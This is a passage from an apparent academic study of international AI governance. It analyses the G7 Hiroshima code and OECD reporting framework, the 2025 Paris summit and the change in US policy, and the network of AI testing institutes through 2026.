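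The norms in these texts did not strictly contradict one another, which is unsurprising because they required so little of anyone. The summits emphasised safety and the UN emphasised development, but a government could pursue both, and by mid-2024 each side had adopted some of the other's language. The serious tension was between equal access to AI, which the United States and China both endorsed in New York, and American controls on technology for China. *Global Governance of Digital Economy* (Abecassis, 2024), a paper for a European regulation think tank, argues that the two countries' geopolitical rivalry is one reason a unified regime is impossible. This may be right, but countries can cooperate without a unified regime, as climate governance showed.

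The actor constellation was mixed. The United States supported every major forum except China's own initiative. China backed the UN, signed at Bletchley and attended at Seoul, but stayed outside the groups that planned to test models and define thresholds. It had not yet founded a rival organisation. Like the United States in the climate case, China remained partly outside some of the main arrangements while cooperating in others.

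Cooperative fragmentation is therefore the best description of the architecture at the end of 2024. This judgement is less certain for frontier risk alone, because the practical work on testing and thresholds took place almost entirely without China. The cooperation also depended on the United States being willing to take part in so many forums at once. Csernatoni warned in October that the US presidential election, which Donald Trump won in November, could lead to a sharp change of direction among signatories of the Council of Europe convention.

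## The Hiroshima code of conduct and its reporting system, 2023 to 2026

Participants at Bletchley expected the G7's code of conduct to become a baseline for frontier AI companies, and the leaders at Seoul agreed to support its use. The code is therefore the best place to look for synergy. If the forums reinforce one another, a company should be able to satisfy several governments by following one set of practices and describing them in one report.

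### Eleven voluntary actions

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, G7 leaders issued 11 guiding principles and a longer code of conduct listing the actions developers should take. In a joint statement, the G7 (2023) promised to review both documents as the technology changed.

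The first six actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* deal with managing risk. Under these actions, developers should test for risks and reduce them throughout a system's life, watch for misuse after release, publish what each system can and cannot do, share information about incidents, adopt and disclose a risk management policy, and protect their models from theft. The other five actions cover the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, work on problems such as climate change and global health, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

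The code is more specific about frontier risk than the Bletchley Declaration. Under the code, developers should consider whether a model could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain, help attackers find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or copy itself. But the code sets no threshold at which a developer must stop. Its closest provision is that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", and each developer decides what counts as substantial.

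The G7 offered the code as voluntary guidance while governments worked out more lasting rules, and let each jurisdiction apply the actions in its own way. It also promised to develop monitoring tools, which became the reporting system.

### The Friends Group

Japan set up the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 for countries outside the G7 that wanted to support the process. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* put the initial membership at more than 49 countries and regions. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, and a parallel Partners' Community had 38 companies and organisations, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). The group extends well beyond rich democracies, with members including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but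 China has not joined.

Membership requires very little of a government, which expresses support for the "spirit" of the process but does not have to write the code into law or persuade its companies to report. Thirty-four members attended the March 2026 meeting in Tokyo, with Brazil as an observer. At the meeting, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced an action plan of voluntary projects, mostly seminars, training courses and web pages. One project, planned by Japan and Singapore, would address fragmentation directly by mapping the code against the expanded AI governance guide of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. A workshop by SaferAI, a European nonprofit, was the only project explicitly about frontier AI.

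### How a company reports

In March 2024 G7 ministers committed to developing the monitoring tools with the OECD's help. After a pilot with 20 organisations, the OECD opened its reporting framework in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI Action Summit. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process), a Brookings study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account of the first round of reporting.

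An organisation first had to be eligible, which meant having its base in a member country of the OECD or GPAI, or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's AI principles. It then answered 39 questions in seven sections:

1. how it finds and assesses risks
2. how it reduces those risks and keeps its systems secure
3. what it publishes about its advanced AI systems
4. who oversees AI inside the organisation, and how it handles incidents
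5. how it labels AI-generated content
6. what research it does on safety and harm to society
7. how its work benefits people and the wider world.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* includes many open-ended questions, such as how an organisation defines different types of AI risk and how it tests whether a system is fit to leave development. Other questions need only a yes or no, such as whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks. Each organisation chose how much to write and whether to describe one model or the whole company. The OECD published the answers on its website and encouraged annual updates.

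Nobody checks whether the answers are true. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) point out in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* that the OECD says it does not assess them. A place on the OECD's list is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code, according to Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025).

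By late November 2025, 24 organisations had reported. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by an American policy group, puts the total at 25 in May 2026. Nine of the first 24 were Japanese and seven were American. The 24 ranged from Microsoft, which submitted 60 pages, to a South Korean preparatory school and three firms with fewer than ten employees.

Of the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments at the summit itself, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI appear in Bogen and colleagues' list of submissions. Meta, Mistral and xAI are missing, although Meta and Mistral had served on the task force that helped shape the framework. No Chinese developer reported, and none based in China could have, because China meets none of the three eligibility conditions.

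The same rule excluded organisations from 13 countries in the Friends Group itself, including the United Arab Emirates, where G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based. Both organisations, along with China's Zhipu, had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but they could not describe them in the G7's reporting system. The OECD could have avoided this failure of integration by admitting companies according to what they build instead of where they are based.

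### What the reports contain

The reports contain some useful information on frontier risk. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found in the first 20 submissions that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that large technology firms paid more attention to systemic risks than smaller ones. Several participants also said that preparing a report had improved coordination between their technical, legal and executive teams. Ema and colleagues heard much the same in interviews with 11 of the reporting companies. These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from the companies themselves.

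Outsiders learned less from the reports. Bogen and colleagues found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies seldom separated what they already did from what they planned or were trying out, and they described safety evaluations without giving error rates or benchmark results. Some of the leading developers mainly linked to documents they had already published, so readers who wanted details had to rely on the companies' own web pages, which could change. Thirteen submissions described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with material on specific models, and only one was mainly about specific models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, which makes the study's criticism of large developers somewhat more persuasive.

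Comparing companies' reports would make them more useful, but many companies resist it. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking to a meeting of participants in June 2025, some objected strongly. The OECD sides with the companies, arguing that rankings could penalise honesty and deter participation. Ema and colleagues suggest leaving audits to a separate mechanism, while Bogen and colleagues want each report to state which parts an independent auditor has checked, when, and with what findings. Bogen and colleagues' proposal seems better because it would show readers which claims had been tested without ranking anyone, though it would still depend on companies agreeing to audits.

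### The May 2026 revision

On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework. It distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and has a simpler format for small and medium-sized firms.

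The new questions are closer to the language agreed in Seoul. In the first question of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, an organisation can tick a box to say that it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires safeguards when a model reaches them. Another question invites organisations to describe contexts in which their systems could pose intolerable risk. Ticked boxes are easy to compare, but they do not show where a company has set its thresholds or whether its safeguards work.

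Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied how 200 of the world's largest companies disclose AI risks. In *Unmitigated?*, they regard version 2.0 as an improvement but point out that a company could complete it without naming any risk it faces or saying which safeguard addresses which risk. They describe the framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified", and the revision did not change this.

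More than 50 organisations had pledged to report under version 2.0 when it was launched. They include Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Cohere, which had not reported in the first round. RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and the online retailer Zalando also pledged. Anthropic and Google, which had reported in 2025, were not on the list, and neither were Meta and xAI. The OECD could therefore receive many more reports without learning much more about the most capable models.

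### The code beside the Seoul commitments and the EU code

The case for synergy rests on how much the code has in common with what companies have promised elsewhere. The most important comparisons are with the Seoul commitments and with the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Here "GPAI" means general-purpose AI, not the Global Partnership on AI. The EU code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

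| Practice | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | Can one document serve all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Action 1: internal and independent external tests at several stages, particularly before release | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, during training | Evaluate systemic risks throughout the model's life, often using at least state-of-the-art methods | Largely, if the tests meet the EU standard |
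| Risk policy | Action 5: adopt, disclose and update a policy, with no thresholds required | Publish a framework with thresholds and a promise to halt if safeguards fall short | Adopt a state-of-the-art framework for keeping systemic risks acceptable | Yes, if the company writes it to the stricter standards |
| Reports on models | Action 3: publish a report on every significant new release | Be open about how the framework is applied, except for sensitive details | Send a report to the EU's AI Office before release, and publish a summary where necessary | Partly, because the regulator needs details the public version may omit |
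| Incidents | Action 4: share information "as appropriate" with other companies, governments and the public | Work towards sharing information | Report serious incidents to the AI Office | No |

None of these lines contradicts another, even in the broad sense. A company that tests more thoroughly for the EU also better meets the Hiroshima and Seoul standards. The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments overlap even more closely on security. Both call for safeguards against insider threats and mention unreleased model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model.

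Companies already reuse their work. Anthropic says in the Friends Group's action plan that it reports through the OECD framework on how it implements its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own framework for severe risks. There are also signs that EU law influences what companies report to the G7. Many of the first reports emphasised EU legislation as a guide to company policy, according to Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*

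*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest version of this argument. It describes the OECD framework as an "anchor" for other instruments on risk management, and as a "hook" when it connects to the EU's transparency obligations. On this view, governance can be coherent without a single set of rules if the instruments connect well. Participants in the discussion it summarises suggested mapping the G7 code against national and technical standards, to show companies that complying with one largely satisfies the others.

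The table supports this for testing and risk policies, but the benefit is mainly one-way. A framework that meets the EU or Seoul standard will usually satisfy the Hiroshima code as well, but a Hiroshima report that describes a risk policy without thresholds meets neither the EU nor the Seoul standard. The Hiroshima questionnaire covers a whole organisation and is updated about once a year, so it cannot replace a report on a particular model before release or a prompt notice to a regulator after a serious incident. It also does not replace the report on each major release that the Hiroshima code itself recommends, because the OECD asks whether companies publish such reports but does not require them as part of a submission.

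Reusing documents also carries their weaknesses from one regime to the next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the safety frameworks that companies published after Seoul, found that only three providers committed to ongoing public disclosure of their risk assessments. A company that links its OECD report to a vague framework saves itself work without telling the public anything new.

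### What the G7 leaders adopted at Évian

The reporting system also depends on political support, which was less visible in 2026. At their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, G7 leaders planned to use the outcomes of the Hiroshima Process to build trust in AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders' texts from the summit in Évian, France, on 15 to 17 June 2026 did not mention the process. The OECD had launched version 2.0 of the reporting system in Paris less than three weeks earlier, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers.

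The leaders adopted nine declarations, and the one on children made the clearest commitments on AI. It called for safety by design, age-appropriate AI systems and coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It also favoured a compatible framework among advanced economies over isolated national rules. The leaders' other discussions of AI focused on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. At a working lunch, they met executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Meta. Meta was not among the first 24 organisations to report.

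The omission does not mean the leaders withdrew their support. The French presidency issued its own press release about the relaunched framework, and child safety is a legitimate subject for a G7 summit. But public attention from heads of government is one of the few ways a voluntary system can put pressure on companies. Several of the most important developers were at the summit, and the leaders could have asked in writing for reports from all of them.

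### Integration, norms and actors

The Hiroshima Process is better connected to other institutions than most of the forums created in 2023. The OECD runs its reporting system, leaders at the Seoul summit supported its code, and the OECD and Japan held a session on the framework in New Delhi in February 2026, during the week of the AI summit there. These links help people exchange information and align their vocabulary, but they do not give the G7 any authority over the summits, the EU or the UN, so integration remains loose.

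The Hiroshima code's norms are compatible with those of Seoul and the EU, but less demanding on the points that are most important for frontier risk, above all thresholds and incidents. This compatibility matters more than agreement on a word such as "trustworthy" because it concerns what a developer should do, and a company can already use some of the same work for all three.

Participation extends beyond the G7 but is still partial. The 66 members of the Friends Group are about a third of the UN's membership, and many have promised only general support. Five leading American developers have submitted reports, but China has not joined the group and its companies do not take part in the reporting system. The process therefore has too few members to count as the core institution.

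As of December 2026, the Hiroshima Process cooperates with other Western AI governance initiatives, with some synergy on testing and risk policies. It has little contact with China. Its eligibility rules exclude Chinese developers, but nothing in the code conflicts with China's own call for testing, risk assessment and human control.

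## The Paris summit and the change in United States policy during 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. It was the first test of how his administration would treat international AI forums. China signed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. According to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, the international consensus on regulating safe AI appeared to have been "shattered".

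The hosts of the Paris summit had already moved the agenda away from frontier risk, which weakened the consensus on that risk more than the two refusals did.

### From Bletchley's agenda to the Paris agenda

France wanted a much bigger event than Britain had held. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to 100 people from about 30 countries, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. France also used the summit to announce more than €109 billion in investment commitments. The Bletchley signatories had planned further "AI Safety Summits", but South Korea left "safety" out of the title in 2024 and France replaced it with "action".

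The two final texts show how far the agenda had moved.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Paris statement, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | No reference; the one danger described as a risk is to "information integrity" |
| Testing | Developers responsible for safety, including through testing; governments to develop tools and expertise | No commitment on testing models; "audit" is one item in a list of subjects for technical assistance |
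| Access | A short passage welcoming help for developing countries | The first of six priorities, with a new platform and incubator for "public interest AI" |
| Sustainability | AI as an aid to clean energy, biodiversity and climate policy | AI's own energy use too, with an observatory at the International Energy Agency |
| Work | Employment as one of many areas where AI brings risks | A priority, with a network of observatories to study jobs and training |

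The statement does have a paragraph on trust and safety. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" companies' voluntary commitments. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the statement as building on the two earlier declarations. That description is generous, because the signatories did not take up the most important unfinished work. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready for the French summit, but the Paris statement contains neither thresholds nor a plan for developing them.

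The summit was also the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. CSIS reports that many companies met the deadline. But none presented its framework at the event, where they preferred to talk about new products. The governments gave them no collective response.

The Paris statement did more than the Bletchley Declaration to link the summits with other institutions. The Bletchley Declaration referred only to "existing international fora", whereas the Paris statement acknowledged by name the work of the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the European Union, the African Union, the G7 and the G20. The Paris signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, and to align existing efforts so that they complement one another. Their list of coming milestones included China's World AI Conference in Shanghai.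 The summit series was therefore forming closer ties with other forums as it gave up the subject that had distinguished it from them.

### Critics and organisers

Researchers and campaigners concerned with frontier risk had expected this. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, published a 30 January draft of the statement that is almost identical to the final version. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute, objected that the draft offered only "platitudes" and nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it a wasted opportunity to build on Bletchley and Seoul. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

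The omission seems to have been at least partly deliberate. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was no evidence. Yet the first International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, had come out only a week before the summit. CSIS found lively discussion of loss of control at the roughly 100 side events, where Bengio spoke often. These events kept researchers in touch but could not commit any government to act.

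The organisers instead measured success by inclusivity and consensus, which Macron and Bouverot emphasised when they opened the event, according to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025). The case for their approach is that most governments have no frontier developer to supervise but worry about jobs, electricity and being left behind, so a summit on those subjects gives them a reason to attend. CSIS regards the Paris statement as the most inclusive of the three summits' declarations.

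The lists of signatories support this only in part. The Canadian copy names 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Other counts are slightly higher. Climate Action gives 61 countries, perhaps because some signed late. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, reporting for Reuters, quoted the French presidency as expecting that more might sign.

Of the 28 countries that the UK government originally listed under the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed again in Paris. The six missing from the Canadian list of Paris signatories are the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Thirty-six countries on the Paris list were not on the original Bletchley list, but 21 of them are EU members, which the EU had already represented at Bletchley, and another, New Zealand, had joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2024. The broader agenda therefore added 14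 countries from outside the EU, including Mexico, Norway, Thailand and Uruguay, and raised the number of African signatories from three to seven.

This was a gain in participation, especially with the African Union Commission added. But the United States, which has the most frontier developers, and the United Kingdom, which founded the summit series, did not sign the declaration. That trade-off might be good for a forum on development, but it is poor for a forum on frontier risk, because governments without frontier companies have much less influence over how those companies train and test their models.

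### Why Washington and London refused

The United States never gave an official reason for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS reports that the Americans objected to what they saw as too much emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental problems. This explanation fits the administration's domestic policies, but it is second-hand.

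The British government explained that it agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a government minister, gave the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later. Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

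Some observers doubted the British explanation. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it would keep open opportunities to work with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. A British source quoted by PYMNTS said the government had been unable to change specific wording, and contrasted the French approach with that of the 2023 summit. The minister's letter does not settle the matter because it mostly repeats the original press statement. But a complaint about weak treatment of security is consistent with Britain's decision, within days, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

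If both explanations are right, the two governments refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. Britain wanted more attention to one kind of danger, while the United States wanted less of the social and environmental agenda. They did not form a bloc with a shared alternative.

The refusals were also not a sudden response to events in Paris. Transformer had described American officials as unlikely to sign, based on the leaked draft. Bradley had argued that signing a similar final text would not be in the new administration's interest, and that Britain should then consider declining too. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that by 6 February, four days before the summit opened, every member state's delegation had voted to endorse the statement, which left little time to rewrite it to suit the United States.

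The statement's content suited China, although The Washington Times (2025) called China's signature unexpected. The resolution China sponsored at the UN General Assembly in 2024 also aimed to close digital divides, build capacity in developing countries and give the UN a role. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing offered to work with other countries on AI security. Signing required little of China and aligned it with the majority, unlike the United States.

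### Vance's argument

Vice President JD Vance set out the American position on the summit's second day. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He argued that the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

He made two arguments against regulation. The first was that rules written now could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He cited the EU's data protection law, which he blamed for endless compliance costs that led some small firms to block European users altogether. The second was that established companies are often the ones that ask for safety regulation, so governments should consider whether it protects the public or protects those companies from competitors.

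Vance wanted "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI technology instead of strangling it, and invited other countries to follow the American model. He also warned them that buying subsidised technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but his examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment.

Near the end of the speech, Vance added that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window" (RedState, *Lightning in a Bottle*, 2025). On this basis, Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, gave the speech a fairly hopeful reading in *Emergency blog post*, though he admitted that he was reading between the lines. He thought Vance might accept light regulation aimed only at extreme risks, and he welcomed the promise to protect AI technology and chips from theft. He also considered Vance's brief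 acknowledgement of safety stronger in some respects than the leaked summit statement.

He also argued that the case against established companies is weak because big technology firms are not alone in warning of serious near-term risks. Their staff also kept raising the alarm under this administration, despite having little incentive to do so. Suspicion of a company's motives is a good reason to examine the rule it proposes, but it does not show that the danger is unreal.

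European leaders were closer to Vance on economics than the mood at the summit suggested. Macron spent two days promoting investment, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced plans to mobilise €200 billion for AI. CSIS concluded that the Trump administration agreed with Macron's decision to shift emphasis from rights and risks to opportunity. Macron still defended regulation, telling the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward", and Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* reports that he closed the summit by calling for international governance.

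### American policy from January to September

The speech continued a change of policy that began on Trump's first day in office, when he revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The reference article *AI Action Plan* contrasts the old order's emphasis on safety, risk management and equity with the new administration's emphasis on deregulation and competition with China. Trump issued a replacement order in January that called for an AI action plan.

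In June the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre continued to evaluate frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, now as part of national security policy. It also took on the job of opposing what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

The White House published *Winning the AI Race*, its AI Action Plan, on 23 July. Loeb & Loeb's *What To Know About "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, all aimed at "global AI dominance". The plan's introduction, reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), states, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". If that is true, exports matter more than declarations in setting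 international standards.

The plan still has a policy for international organisations. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) notes that opposition to Chinese influence in them is a recurring theme, and ABS-CBN's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* quotes the call to "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies". The White House also complained that bodies including the UN, the OECD and the G7 had produced too many burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. It proposed using the American position inside such bodies to argue for lighter rules and American values, which suggests that it did not plan to leave them.

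The administration was less accommodating toward its partners. The plan describes them largely as potential customers or as obstacles to be brought into line, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, and recommends pressing allies, under threat of penalty, to match American export controls. An executive order on AI exports, also from July, aimed to spread American technology, standards and governance models around the world.

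Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, made the bluntest statement in September at a UN Security Council debate convened by South Korea. He said the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control" on AI or govern it globally. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* notes that the General Assembly held the launch meeting of the Global Dialogue the next day. Axios (2025) inferred that the United States might stay outside any future global agreement on handling AI disasters.

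Kratsios's remark about existential risk is harder to reconcile with Brundage's hopeful reading than anything Vance had said. Together with CAISI's new role, it suggests that the administration took misuse by hostile states and terrorists seriously but was impatient with warnings about loss of control. In 2023 the United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised both concerns.

### Leaving, refusing and opposing

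These acts have quite different effects, though accounts of this period often treat them all as an American withdrawal from AI governance. A state that leaves a forum gives up its vote and usually stops funding it. A state that only refuses to sign a text can still sign the next one. A state that stays and opposes a norm may weaken the norm more than it could from outside, but other members can still bargain with that state.

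| Act in 2025 | Classification |
|---|---|
| Trump revokes the 2023 executive order (January) | Domestic policy |
| The US delegation attends the Paris summit but does not sign (February) | Refusing a text |
| Vance argues against precautionary regulation in Paris (February) | Staying while opposing a norm |
| The Commerce Department turns its safety institute into CAISI (June) | Domestic policy, with a new aim abroad |
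| The United States announces that it will leave UNESCO (July) | Leaving a forum |
| The Action Plan calls for countering China and heavy regulation within international bodies (July) | Staying while opposing a norm |
| Kratsios rejects centralised control in the Security Council (September) | Staying while opposing a norm |

The United States' departure from UNESCO, which takes effect at the end of December 2026, is the only actual withdrawal in the table. Washington objected mainly to the organisation's social and cultural agenda and its admission of Palestine as a member, rather than to its work on AI. The United States will still be leaving the body responsible for the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, though that text has little to do with frontier risk.

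In most other cases, the administration stayed in international forums and voiced its opposition from within. It could therefore return to the summit series a year later without having to rejoin anything. Kratsios led the American delegation to New Delhi in February 2026, where he repeated the rejection of global governance, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports.

### Did Paris make the fragmentation conflictive?

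A missing signature is not enough to show that Paris turned cooperative fragmentation into conflictive fragmentation. Core norms would also have to conflict, and the major actors would have to support different institutions. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a "three-way rift" between the United States, Europe and China. They were clearly divided over economic and regulatory policy, but much of the dispute concerned the EU's own laws, which lie outside the international architecture.

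The summit statement came closest to broadly contradicting American policy in its signatories' wish to avoid "market concentration", since the United States was pursuing dominance and success in one aim would make the other harder. But this wish was part of a single line in a list of six priorities, and the signatories attached no measures to it. The two sides also differed over inclusion and the environment, though a government can export American AI systems and also help to close digital divides. Frontier safety was not the point of dispute in the statement itself, because the French organisers and the Trump administration both wanted to talk about opportunity. Binding rules were not in dispute either, because the statement contained none.

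The Paris summit is therefore mainly a case of one major actor withholding support, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol. Biermann and colleagues still classified climate governance as cooperative, partly because the United States remained in the UN climate convention. By that standard, attending the summit but refusing to sign a non-binding statement falls well short of conflict. The American absence from Kyoto left a large share of the world's emissions outside the protocol's limits, whereas an American signature in Paris would not have limited any AI models, because the statement set no limits.

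The comparison is less reassuring in another respect, because the climate convention gave the United States and its critics a common objective and a permanent place to argue about it, and AI governance has no equivalent. The closest substitutes are the Bletchley Declaration and the General Assembly resolution that the United States sponsored in March 2024, but neither is binding or has a secretariat. In September, Kratsios dismissed existential risk and global governance, ideas on which those texts partly rested.

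Kratsios's September remarks are therefore better evidence of norm conflict than the February summit, but how much conflict they show depends on what he meant. If he was rejecting a central authority with power over national AI policy, almost nobody at the UN was proposing one. The Secretary-General's advisory body had recommended a distributed architecture, and the Paris signatories had asked only for a scientific panel and a dialogue. If he was rejecting any common international principles, he was contradicting commitments the United States accepted in 2023 and 2024. The Action Plan supports the first, narrower reading, because it recommends shaping the work of international bodies from inside.

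American conduct in 2025 therefore made the governance architecture less cooperative but did not by itself make it conflictive. The United States no longer reliably supported common texts and openly opposed some of the ideas in them, though it continued to attend, argue and negotiate. Neither the United States nor Britain used the Paris summit to found a rival institution.

The change of agenda harmed work on frontier risk more than the refusals to sign the Paris statement did. Even if the United States had signed, the work on thresholds would still have stalled, because the 58 countries that signed had not asked anyone to continue it.

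## The testing institutes and the New Delhi summit, 2024 to 2026

After Paris, the state institutes that test AI models were the most likely bodies to continue the work begun at Bletchley. They had launched an international network in November 2024, as leaders at Seoul had planned, and it outlasted the change in American policy. Its members have run three joint tests, the first just before the launch, and published shared guidance on how to evaluate models. But they have no common task beyond improving their methods, and governments did not give them one at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

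### Ten members and a new name

The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 and became its first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three priorities: managing the risks of synthetic content, testing foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) and assessing the risks of advanced AI systems. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced a joint statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations, and they have no power to bind companies or other governments.

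The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is almost the same group that agreed on testing at Bletchley, except that Kenya has joined and Germany and Italy now take part only through the EU. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out that China, which had attended the Bletchley summit, was absent.

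In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and removed "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

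The United States still takes part, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) hosted the San Diego meeting. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, published in February 2026 by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that CAISI participates to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for American interests. This is the AI Action Plan's approach of shaping international bodies from inside. The stated aim of countering authoritarian influence also makes Chinese membership very unlikely, since that presumably means countering China's.

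NIST noted that the network's preliminary conclusions reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists eight points of agreement. Under these, evaluators should define their objectives before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the tests, check the results for errors, report uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. Most of this is ordinary scientific practice, but the joint tests had shown how easily evaluators could get it wrong.

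All ten members, including the United States, still belonged to the network when it met in Seoul in July 2026. By then it had completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for independent evaluators and builds on a NIST publication. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), which settings make results comparable, and how to draw out a model's best performance. The members plan to work next on guidance for testing AI agents.

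### Three joint tests

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Anonymised models, both open and closed |
| Tasks | Arithmetic problems, reading comprehension and multilingual questions | Harmful requests; cybersecurity | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information by agents; cybersecurity |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
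| Lead institutes | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| American role | Joint lead | Advice and analysis on cybersecurity | None |

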